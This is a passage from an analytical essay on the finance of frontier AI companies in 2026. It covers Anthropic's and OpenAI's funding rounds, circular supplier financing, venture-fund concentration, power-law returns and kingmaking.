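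Some of the spending can be recovered. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPU chips in Epoch AI's example, the lenders can have them sold or leased to someone else. SpaceX trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centers and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A company that can lease out its chips after a failure risks less by entering the market, but it cannot recover the cost of a training run or the salaries of the people who designed it.

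In Sutton's model, buyers agree on which product is best and rivals cannot copy it. AI customers' needs vary, such as coding, a particular language or keeping data in their own country, and a smaller company can specialize in one of these. Competitors also learn from published research and each other's products, so they can reach a given quality for less than the leader paid.

In Sutton's model, every firm can borrow as much as it needs. A fourth firm stays out because it would lose money, even if investors would fund it. The three that remain earn very little because they have to keep outspending each other. The model is therefore a reason to expect few frontier AI companies, but not a reason to value their shares highly. To value them highly, investors need to believe that the leaders can eventually compete less hard, or that their lead will keep growing.

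### Does a lead in capital last?

According to fundraising documents that the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and expected its next frontier model to require $1 billion of spending over 18 months. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Training those models would take large amounts of capital, so the prediction implied that only well-funded companies could keep competing.

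Anthropic correctly predicted that costs would rise but greatly underestimated by how much. In the first half of 2026, its monthly spending on compute alone was about 27 times the monthly spending that the $1 billion plan implied for the entire model.

A lead could last because current revenue pays for future training, or because AI speeds up the research that produces the next model. Anthropic's prospectus emphasizes the second possibility. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI takes over much of the work of improving itself. Rijo reported that the prospectus's November amendment said Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI. If that happens, a lead of a few months could become much longer, unless competitors reach the same point soon afterward.

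Companies that are already large also have an advantage in getting computing power. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it competes for compute with some of the world's richest technology companies, and that its suppliers may put their own AI products first. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's growth, since lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a program Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But for most of the loans, Broadcom or Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders without Broadcom's support, who would also be repaid later, wanted 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. A newcomer without such backers would presumably pay more or get no loan.

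A new company could still join the frontier in 2023. Musk announced xAI that July, three months after TechCrunch's report, and by early 2026 it was one of the four companies that took most of the world's venture money. Its history suggests that a newcomer can get in if it has tens of billions of dollars, but offers little encouragement to founders with less.

The cost of matching an existing model, by contrast, falls quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the original compute, and cheaper chips lower the cost further. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not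 including earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can host the same model, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheaper open-weight model. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* called it the first major crack in the case for easy returns from frontier AI companies. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then endorsed the use of excellent open models, and Microsoft, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Axios noted that they all probably expect open models to increase demand for what they sell.

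The same article gives the best reason for doubt. In early 2025, its author had suggested that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much more powerful models and massively increased their revenue. Many customers evidently pay more for the best available model even when last year's quality is nearly free. They could become less willing to do so once cheap models are good enough for most tasks, but revenue from a period of rapid improvement can't show when that will happen.

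About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reported, and many contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. So far, these customers have not left in large numbers. Rijo reported net revenue retention of approximately 900% in September 2026, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But this measures how fast their use of AI grew, and a customer can spend more on Claude while testing a cheaper model for the same work.

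Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, little more than 1% of the computing commitments it reported in November. If competition forces prices down, its customers can pay less almost immediately, while some of its suppliers can demand payment even for computers it does not use.

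## Who supplies the money

US venture funds are too small to pay for the largest AI rounds. *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) reports that these funds raised $66.7 billion from their limited partners in 2025, a little over half of what OpenAI raised in one round in March 2026. At the end of September 2025, the funds held $278.5 billion in committed capital they had not yet invested, less than the $412.7 billion that US startups raised in the first half of 2026. Technology companies supplied much of the rest, including several that sell chips and computing to the companies they invest in.

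### Two rounds by type of investor

Three companies agreed to provide 90% of OpenAI's $122 billion. Bloomberg reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. If the $122 billion includes that money, Microsoft and the 24 investment firms OpenAI named contributed less than $9 billion, or about 7%.

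Anthropic's $65 billion round in May had a different mix of investors. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, supplied $15 billion, or 23%, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to Anthropic (2026). The other $50 billion came from investment firms and three makers of memory chips, in undisclosed amounts.

| Type of investor | OpenAI, March 2026 ($122 billion) | Anthropic, May 2026 ($65 billion) |
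|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Amazon $50 billion; Nvidia $30 billion; Microsoft, undisclosed | Cloud companies $15 billion; Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, undisclosed |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Not on the list |
| Venture firms | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Thrive, Insight and others | Sequoia, Greenoaks, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and others |
| Public-market investors | T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, BlackRock funds, D1 and others | Capital Group, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Baillie Gifford and others |
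| Sovereign wealth funds | MGX (Abu Dhabi), Temasek (Singapore) | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
| Private equity firms | TPG, Blackstone | Blackstone, Brookfield |
| Individuals through banks | More than $3 billion | No amount disclosed |
| Special-purpose vehicles | No amount disclosed | No amount disclosed |

Sovereign wealth funds invest a government's money. Public-market investors mainly buy listed shares, but they are not clearly separate from venture firms, since firms such as Coatue and Dragoneer buy both listed and private shares. A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to make one purchase, often with money from many smaller investors. Some of the named firms may have invested through such vehicles, which would make the original source of the money harder to trace.

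Venture firms therefore supplied at most 7% of OpenAI's round. They may have supplied much more of Anthropic's, which four investment firms led. The two rounds also differ in how quickly the cash arrives. Amazon paid OpenAI only $15 billion at the start, and SoftBank spread its $30 billion over three payments ending in October, according to The Information.

In the first quarter of 2026, deals with at least one corporate investor made up 89.9% of US deal value, and deals with a private equity firm made up 89.0%. The two percentages overlap almost completely because each includes the full value of every deal that such an investor joined, however little it contributed. We therefore can't tell from market-wide statistics on investor types who supplied the money.

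### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends money on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a well-documented case.

1. Amazon invested $18 billion by June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the breakdown: $8 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $5 billion in each of Anthropic's two rounds of 2026. Amazon exchanged cash for an asset, so the investment itself did not reduce its profit.
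2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division from May 2026 through April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. It owes this amount even if it does not use the computers.
3. As Amazon delivers the computing capacity, Anthropic pays for it and Amazon records revenue.
4. When the price of Anthropic's shares rises, Amazon raises the value of its stake in its accounts and records a gain. From January to September 2026, its private investments brought gains of $62.9 billion, most of them on Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

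If Anthropic spent all of Amazon's $18 billion on Amazon's cloud, it would cover 16% of the commitment, or about 20 months of spending at the average rate. Amazon also had $15 billion left to provide under a financing facility, which would raise the share to 30%. Anthropic has to get at least 70% of the money from customers, other investors or lenders.

The numbers for Google are similar. It invested about $23 billion before Anthropic's listing and another $10 billion at the listing price, while Anthropic committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google through July 2033. Google's investment could therefore pay for at most 27% of the commitment. According to a draft of the prospectus reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised.

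Some of the funding also depends on how the business develops. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the exact targets in the published contracts. Conditions like these protect the investor, but the money could stop arriving just when slow growth makes Anthropic need it.

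More suppliers invested when Anthropic went public. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of the chip maker TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of shares, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). These shares have no voting rights, but the suppliers can still influence Anthropic through the price and availability of computing.

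Amazon's paper gains are much larger than its investment. At the listing price of $83 a share, its 14.6% stake in Anthropic was worth about $161 billion. Amazon's early notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, so most of the gain comes from having invested early. The same increase in value added to Anthropic's reported loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, including $72.4 billion from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts. Neither Amazon's gain nor that part of Anthropic's loss involved a cash payment.

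A supplier that invests in a round also helps support the price at which it values the shares it already owns. Amazon provided only about 8% of the money in Anthropic's May round, and outside firms led it, so the $965 billion valuation did not depend mainly on Amazon's willingness to pay. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is weaker evidence of what independent investors would pay, because Amazon and Nvidia provided two thirds of the money, although large financial investors also joined that round and some co-led it.

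### When supplier financing overstates demand

Suppliers of expensive equipment have long financed their customers. An aircraft maker may lend an airline money to buy planes, and the airline repays the loan from ticket sales. This practice, called vendor finance, lets a customer buy sooner without creating false demand, as long as the customer can eventually pay from its own sales.

Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is close to this traditional form. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion after five years. The rate is slightly above the 8.5% that some outside lenders wanted for financing Anthropic's chips, so Broadcom does not appear to be lending at a discount. But it is taking a risk,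 because it supplies equipment now and depends on Anthropic's future success for payment.

Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a special-purpose vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. None of this debt counts as venture capital, so the funding totals leave out much of suppliers' support for Anthropic's purchases.

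Circular financing is misleading when the supplier's own money funds most of the sales, because it makes outside demand look higher than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that has no customers, and the AI company spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit, but it has $4 billion less cash than before and holds shares in a company with no income. If those shares become worthless, it has to write off $10 billion, which turns the $6 billion profit into a $4 billion loss.

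Anthropic is far from this extreme. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of the money it has raised is still in reserve. So far, then, it has paid its suppliers mostly with money from its customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude. Their marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). This is weak evidence of circular demand, because the three companies collect the money from customers and pass it on after taking a fee. But the prospectus also describes them as customers, and any money they spend on Claude for their own use would be circular demand.

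Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totaled at least $276.2 billion in early November, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The commitments to Google and Microsoft had grown by about $24 billion since the draft prospectus of September. Cloud companies can count signed contracts like these in their backlog, which is their total of undelivered orders. A larger backlog shows that Anthropic expects more demand, but its own customers have not yet promised to pay for it. An obligation to pay regardless of use protects a supplier if Anthropic changes its plans, but not if Anthropic runs out of money.

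The risk is greater with OpenAI, whose plans to 2030 require about $278 billion of outside money, some of it from suppliers. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI's 2026 round came with an agreement for computing capacity, which Converge Digest put at five gigawatts. If Nvidia's chips cost as much per gigawatt as the Google chips behind Anthropic's loans, five gigawatts would cost about $170 billion, and Nvidia's investment would cover less than a fifth of that. It is unclear whether OpenAI's customers will eventually pay for the rest or whether OpenAI will need repeated rounds of new investment.

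### Why LPs back the same few firms

Money is also concentrating among venture firms, for a different reason. Their limited partners are short of cash and put most of what they have for new funds into firms they already know.

US venture funds raised $223.5 billion in 2022 and 70% less in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they raised $47.8 billion, divided as follows:

| Firms, ranked by money raised | Share of new commitments | Amount ($ billion) |
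|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 73.1% | 34.9 |
| Next 10 | 15.4% | 7.4 |
| All others | 11.5% | 5.5 |

Stanford and colleagues named six firms that together raised $36.4 billion: Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Battery Ventures, Kleiner Perkins and Lux Capital. Large firms raise new funds only every few years, so a quarter when several finish at once exaggerates the concentration. But the longer trend is also toward concentration. Experienced firms took 73.7% of the money in 2025 and 90.9% in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in PitchBook's data.

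The cash shortage comes from a lack of exits. Among unicorns, 44.6% had raised their first venture round in 2016 or earlier, so some early investors had been waiting for more than ten years. Among funds started in the past decade, the median fund from each starting year had paid its LPs less cash than they had put in. This is normal for a young fund, but one nearly ten years old should have sold much of what it owns. Venture funds as a whole were also still collecting more from LPs than they returned.

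Headline exit figures are misleading. Exits reached a record $347.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but $250 billion of that was SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, which combined two of Musk's companies. Buyers did not disclose the price in 86.8% of acquisitions, which Stanford and colleagues take as a sign that many companies sold for less than their earlier valuations.

Suppose an LP such as a pension fund plans to put $50 million a year into new venture funds and expects its older funds to return the same amount. If they return only $20 million, it has to take $30 million from elsewhere or cut its new commitments. It cannot easily cut what it has already promised, because existing funds have a contractual right to that money. If it turns down a successful firm, it may lose its place in that firm's later funds, so a manager with no track record is easier to refuse.

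Data on closed funds fit this explanation. In 2021, new managers closed 33% more funds than established ones, according to Stanford. In the first nine months of 2025, established firms closed 12% more funds than new managers and raised three times as much money. The median time to close a fund fell from 15 months in 2025 to eight in early 2026, but this mainly reflects which managers could still close one, rather than easier fundraising.

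The stock market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic should eventually return cash to some LPs. But only funds that own the shares can pay it out, and many of the largest firms manage such funds. If their LPs reinvest with the same managers, the listings could increase concentration while relieving the cash shortage.

Funds of $500 million or more already hold most of the uninvested money in the US. Stanford put their share at 54.8% in the main text of his note, beside a chart for March 31, 2025, and added that they were only 6.1% of the funds closed since 2018. In his summary, he put the share at 58.7%, up from 39.9% ten years earlier, without an exact date. He does not explain why the two figures differ, so they should not be read as growth from 54.8% to 58.7%.

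### How large firms moved into later rounds

US regulation used to keep most venture firms focused on young companies. A firm that manages only venture funds does not have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser. To count as a venture fund under the SEC's rules, a fund can put no more than 20% of its committed capital into anything other than shares bought directly from private companies, cash and similar holdings. Shares bought from employees, from earlier investors or on the stock market count toward the 20%.

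A $10 billion fund under these rules could spend at most $2 billion on such shares. It could keep shares of a company that later went public, but buying more on the stock market would count toward the limit. A registered firm does not face this limit, so it can buy a founder's existing shares, invest just before a listing and add to its stake afterward.

Registered firms need compliance staff, must disclose more and face SEC inspections. These costs are easier to bear for a firm that manages tens of billions of dollars. Stanford argues that registration changed the way many of the largest firms invest, because it let them invest very late and hold public shares for longer. They can now act as venture investors in a company's first round and more like public-market investors in its last. Very large funds also need very large exits, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic suit them.

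The *Strebulaev-Jackson AI Venture Ranking*, published in October 2026, measures which firms have done best from AI so far. Ilya Strebulaev, one of its two authors, also worked on the estimate of Square's value. The ranking reviewed 2,254 companies, classified 706 as AI businesses and counted investments through August 31, excluding purchases of existing shares. Its model awards points based on a company's valuation, dilution, net profit and other factors, and divides credit between firms and individual investors.

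The top ten venture firms received 60% of the points awarded to the top 100, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz came first with 22,509 points, about 13% of the total, followed by Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures and Sequoia. These shares would be lower if the total included firms outside the top 100.

Investments made since 2023 produced 80% of the points, and much of the value of those investments is still unrealized. If valuations fall, a firm could lose much of its score without selling any shares. Points are not cash or fund returns, and the paper cautions limited partners about relying on the valuations of companies that are still private.

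## Why large funds need very large companies

A $100 million venture fund that owns a tenth of each of its companies at exit can triple its money if those companies are worth $3 billion in total. A $10 billion fund with the same ownership needs companies worth $300 billion in total. Andreessen Horowitz was preparing a fund of that size in late 2025, according to Stanford. Such a fund can hardly reach its target through many moderate successes, because a few investments produce much of the returns in venture capital.

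### How uneven the returns are

According to Stanford's figures, around 80% of venture investments return no more than investors put in, and fewer than 5% return 20 times as much or more. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) covers 2,065 exits by funds backed by the European Investment Fund, a public investor. About 70% of the exits returned less than the amount invested. Only 4% returned more than five times that amount, but they produced almost half of all the proceeds.

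The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. Its formula, in the notation of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) slightly simplified, is:

P(X > x) = (x₀ / x)ᵃ

P(X > x) is the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost, x₀ is the lowest return to which the power law applies, and a is the tail exponent. Doubling x halves this chance if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2, so a lower exponent means more very large returns.

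The return that one investment in 100 exceeds is a good guide to the best return among 100 investments. Setting the chance of a return above x, (x₀ / x)ᵃ, equal to 1/100 gives x = 100^(1/a) × x₀. The average return is a/(a − 1) × x₀ if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Tail exponent | Typical best of 100 (multiple of the minimum) | Average (multiple of the minimum) | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
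|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 80 | 21 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 46 | 6 | 46% |
| 1.3 | 35 | 4.3 | 35% |
| 1.45 | 24 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10% |

A fund with 100 investments has a 37% chance of owning none of the top 1% of companies, and a fund with 20 investments has an 82% chance.

A power law can arise when companies grow exponentially until something stops them. Suppose a company's value grows at a rate g, and the risk that growth stops is λ per year. The chance of still growing after t years is e^(−λt). Reaching x times the starting value takes ln(x)/g years, so the chance of getting there is x^(−λ/g), which is a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of λ/g. Faster or longer-lasting growth lowers the exponent. Prencipe also mentions that early success can help startups raise more capital and attract better people, which helps them grow further.

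### Estimates of the tail exponent

Researchers usually publish the exponent of the density, the curve that gives the relative frequency of each return. It is one higher than the tail exponent, so anyone who mistakes it for the tail exponent will greatly underestimate the chance of a huge success.

For exits above 2.35 times cost, Prencipe estimated a density exponent of 2.45, which means a tail exponent of 1.45. This fit implies that about 0.5% of all the European exits returned at least 20 times cost, far below Stanford's upper limit of 5%. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found a tail exponent of about 1.3 for 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, an online investing platform. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) proposes an exponent of 2.05 as a good fit to several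 industry data sets. This is probably a density exponent, which would make the tail exponent 1.05.

Listed companies are also very unequal in size. According to *Economic Networks* (2022), the market values of the world's 500 largest in March 2021 fit a Pareto tail with infinite variance. Infinite variance implies a tail exponent of 2 or less.

Researchers disagree about whether venture returns follow a power law. If each company's value rises or falls by a random percentage each day, company values will follow a lognormal distribution, which looks similar for ordinary successes but makes extreme ones much rarer. Othman rejected the lognormal because the best AngelList investment had returned more than 100 times its cost, which would be virtually impossible under that distribution. Prencipe could not tell the two distributions apart with 244 exits in the tail, where the rule of thumb is to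 have more than 300.

The AngelList sample is also weaker evidence than it appears, because many of its returns are based on valuations from a company's latest round rather than cash. Prencipe counted only completed exits, but they came from funds that a single public investor had chosen to support. The choice of data can greatly change the estimated return. Returns are easiest to observe for companies that go public or are acquired, and when Cochrane (2005) corrected for this selection, his estimate of the mean return fell from 698% to 59%.

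The exact exponent matters most when it is close to 1. With the 2023 paper's exponent and its minimum return of 0.35 times cost, the average investment would return 7.4 times its cost. But the same paper notes that real returns are limited, with maximums of 50 to 1,000 times cost in the past two decades. Capping returns at 1,000 times cost lowers the average to 2.6 times, and capping them at 50 lowers it to 1.9, so most of the 7.4 comes from successes larger than any in that period.

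Othman (2019) went further and argued that missing the best seed investment can cause "theoretically infinite" regret, because the fitted distribution has no finite average. In an interview with Kauffman Fellows, he said this result emerges only after companies have had some time to grow. The true average can't be infinite, because the economy is finite. The result is still useful because it implies that past averages are a poor guide, since they settle extremely slowly as data accumulate when the exponent is between 1 and 2.

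Investors draw opposite lessons from the power law. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, recommends buying into only seven or eight companies, each with the potential to return ten times the money. Othman simulated random portfolios of ten AngelList investments and found that buying a little of everything did better than 66% of them before fees. But random portfolios are weak evidence about firms that can pick better companies, and the largest funds cannot usefully buy a little of every seed round.

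### The fund-size constraint

How much a fund's companies must be worth follows from three numbers:

Total exit value needed = target multiple × fund size ÷ share owned at exit

With a threefold target, the results are:

| Fund size | 5% owned at exit | 10% owned | 20% owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $6 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion |
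| $10 billion | $600 billion | $300 billion | $150 billion |

These totals cover all the fund's companies, but one company often supplies a large part of them. In Prencipe's data, an exit above five times cost returned 44% of the whole fund on average. If a $10 billion fund owns 10% of a company and needs it to provide half of the $30 billion total, the company must be worth $150 billion. The same calculation for a $100 million fund gives $1.5 billion.

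A large fund could try to collect many smaller successes instead. It would need 100 companies worth $3 billion each, and if one investment in 20 reaches that value, the fund would have to make 2,000 investments. With the $8 billion left after fees, it could put $4 million into each. The money would be enough, but if a partner can look after ten companies, the firm would need 200 partners. Othman quotes a venture investor who thought a billion-dollar exit was "about 10x too small for me."

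The table also understates the target, because the managers keep 20% of the profit. For the LPs of a $10 billion fund to triple their money, the fund must bring in $35 billion, which raises the required exit value to $350 billion at 10% ownership.

For comparison, all US venture-backed exits in the record year of 2021 were worth $862 billion. In December 2025, Stanford wrote that a SpaceX listing at the rumored $1.5 trillion would generate nearly as much exit value as the previous five years combined. Those years therefore averaged a little over $300 billion each, about the exit value a single $10 billion fund needs over its lifetime.

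Several funds can own parts of the same company, so they do not each need a separate $300 billion. But the formula also applies to the whole industry. If US venture funds together own half of their companies at exit, tripling the $223.5 billion they raised in 2022 requires exits worth about $1.3 trillion, well above the 2021 record. Tripling the $66.7 billion they raised in 2025 requires exits worth $400 billion.

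Large funds can ease the constraint by investing later and accepting a lower multiple. Doubling money in three years is a return of 26% a year, whereas tripling it in ten is only 12%. But the same money buys a much smaller share of a late-stage company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, $1 billion bought about 0.12% of the company. Doubling that money requires OpenAI to be worth $1.7 trillion, or more if it sells new shares in the meantime. A late-stage fund therefore depends on very large companies even if it aims for a modest multiple.

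### What a small chance of a trillion dollars is worth

Investors can justify a high price for a young company if they believe it has even a small chance of becoming enormous. Suppose they see a 5% chance that it will be worth $1 trillion in seven years, and count every other outcome as zero:

1. The average outcome is 5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion.
2. At a discount rate of 20% a year, that is worth $50 billion ÷ 1.2⁷ = $14 billion today.
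3. If later rounds halve the investors' percentage of the company, they can pay a price that values it at $7 billion.

If the best outcome is $10 billion instead of $1 trillion, the same calculation gives $70 million. A founder who convinces investors to consider a trillion-dollar outcome, without lowering the probability they assign to the best outcome, raises the price a hundredfold.

The result also depends directly on the 5%, as the table shows for investors who pay the $7 billion price:

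| Actual chance of $1 trillion | Justified price | Expected yearly return at a price of $7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.4 billion | −5% |
| 2% | $2.8 billion | 5% |
| 5% | $7 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $14 billion | 32% |

Nobody can measure such a chance well enough to choose between these rows. If investors followed 20 similar companies for seven years and none reached $1 trillion, they would still have little basis for choosing, because that would happen 82% of the time if each company's chance were 1% and 36% of the time if it were 5%. Prices across the market give a better check. If investors use this reasoning to value 100 companies at $7 billion each, they are expecting five of them to reach $1 trillion.

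Under the power law, a 5% chance of reaching $1 trillion would be unusual. Suppose a promising company has a 5% chance of exceeding $10 billion, and the tail exponent is 1.2. Exceeding a value 100 times larger is about 250 times less likely, so the company has a 0.02% chance of exceeding $1 trillion. That chance alone supports a price of only $28 million. Counting every outcome above $10 billion, weighted by its probability, supports a price of about $420 million. This is six times the $70 million that a 5% chance of reaching $10 billion supports, but far less than the $7 billion that a 5% chance of reaching $1 trillion would support.

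Investors can reply that a leading AI company is not a random draw from past startups. Anthropic's listing at $1.5 trillion shows that the outcome is possible, but not how many of the companies founded since will reach it. An investor who gives a new company a 5% chance is claiming that it is about 250 times more likely to get there than the power law suggests.

An article from the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, argues that investors should worry less about finding rare winners. It found that expected after-tax returns are most sensitive to avoiding losses, then to the price paid, and least sensitive to proportional improvements in finding extreme successes. Prencipe's figures help explain why finding extreme successes ranks last. If a fund found 10% more of the exits that produced nearly half the proceeds, its total proceeds would rise by about 5%. If it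 paid 10% less for every investment, its multiple would rise by 11%. A bet that pays only if one company becomes worth $1 trillion has no other source of proceeds, so a 10% error in the estimated probability produces a 10% error in the bet's estimated value.

### Kingmaking

A fund that needs one very large company may try to create it by "kingmaking," which means funding one company so heavily that customers, employees and rivals treat it as the winner. Customers may then prefer it because they expect it to survive, and other investors may avoid its competitors. If enough people act this way, the company can become the winner.

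Investors can also choose the winners without changing anyone's beliefs. In the theoretical model in *Kingmaking* (Zava, 2026), few funds can afford a frontier model's first training run, and doubling the cost removes about two thirds of the possible backers. At that rate, a tenfold increase would leave fewer than 3% of them. A small group of investors therefore decides, before any customer has tried a product, which companies compete. In the model, this improves the choices only if the group's greater skill outweighs the loss of independent opinions.

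The best evidence on beliefs concerns job seekers. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues (2022) analyzed an experiment that AngelList ran on its recruiting site from February to April 2020. The site showed randomly chosen users a badge, such as "Same Investor as Facebook," on jobs at startups with a top investor. Other randomly chosen users saw a badge on startups that had recently raised money.

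The top-investor badge made users 67% more likely to apply for a given job. It attracted strong and weak candidates alike, so the startups got more applicants of about the same quality. The "recently funded" badge had no significant effect, which suggests that people cared about who had invested rather than whether the startup had recently raised money.

The experiment is strong evidence that a famous investor helps a startup recruit, but weak evidence for kingmaking. It measured applications rather than hires or company success, and neither badge showed the size of a round. The effect was also larger for startups that had not yet reached Series B, so a company as well known as OpenAI probably has much less to gain from an investor's name.

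Brett Calhoun, writing for the venture firm Redbud, argues that kingmaking mostly fails. He points to Convoy, Bird and Fast, which raised enormous sums and failed, and sees early signs of the same pattern in the AI companies Inflection, Adept and Character. He also claims that most rounds of $100 million or more since 2018 have not produced results to match their size, but gives no data. These failures are weak evidence that kingmaking doesn't work, since most venture investments disappoint whatever their size. A fair test would compare similar companies that did and did not receive giant rounds, which is hard because investors do not choose companies at random.

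Heavy funding can help a frontier AI company win even if its investors have no prestige, because the money buys computing power. However, DeepSeek built strong models with far less.

Heavy funding can also make failures more expensive. Suppose a project costs $1 billion, but a $100 million trial would show four times out of five that it has no future. Investors who pay in stages spend $280 million on average, because they usually stop after the trial. Investors who hand over everything at the start can save little by stopping. Zava therefore predicts that companies funded under pressure to invest will fail later and at a larger size, but not more often.

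### When money is abundant

A $10 billion fund with $8 billion to invest over four years must place $2 billion a year. This takes 200 deals of $10 million or four deals of $500 million, and a firm with a limited number of partners has a strong reason to prefer the four. In Zava's model, the price of a deal can therefore include a premium for investing the money on time. The winning investor can also overpay by forgetting that others may have had good reasons to pass.

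*Money Chasing Deals?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) examined more than 4,000 venture investments from 1987 to 1995 to test whether more money flowing into venture funds raises the prices they pay. When inflows doubled, valuations rose by 7% to 21%, after accounting for differences between the companies. The higher prices were not followed by greater success, which suggests that investors were competing for a limited number of attractive companies rather than correctly anticipating better ones.

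More money entering venture funds raises startup prices, but only modestly. US deal value in the first half of 2026 was running at about five times the yearly rate of 2023. If each doubling had the effect that Gompers and Lerner found, prices would rise by roughly 17% to 55%. An increase this large is far outside their data, and they measured money entering venture funds, which fell sharply after 2022 while technology companies invested heavily in AI. Still, abundant money of the kind they studied would not explain a hundredfold rise in the price of a startup, but a change in the outcome investors hope for could.

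Abundant money also changes which companies get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, followed US startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in hot markets were less likely to go public, but those that did were worth more on the day they listed and had more patents and more citations to those patents. This pattern fits investors taking bigger risks on more original ideas. Simply backing worse companies out of carelessness should not have made the successful ones better than usual. The pattern held even for the most experienced venture firms.

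The authors argue that abundant money encourages investors to take these risks. A startup with an unproven idea needs several rounds, and early investors can lose everything if nobody funds the next one, even when the idea is good. In a hot market they worry less about this, so they are more willing to try stranger ideas with a small first investment. A market in which five deals take 73% of the money may not work the same way. Giant rounds for a few companies fund very large bets on similar technology but do little to reassure the early backers of an unusual startup that someone will fund its next round.

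## How the expected size of AI companies has grown

Founders were already claiming markets worth trillions of dollars in 2019. Since then, the largest claims have grown about fivefold, while the highest prices investors pay for young companies have grown about twentyfold.

### From a capped return to a $30 trillion market

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, set up a company that could take investors' money. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit. The cap would matter only if returns could exceed that multiple, yet fewer than 5% of venture investments return even 20 times their cost. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

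At a TechCrunch event in May 2019, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that if the company built a generally intelligent system, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe," and that one group of investors should not own that. (In physics, an event's light cone contains everything it could ever affect.) He also said that OpenAI had never earned any revenue and had no idea how it would. Later claims about how large AI companies could become include dollar figures.

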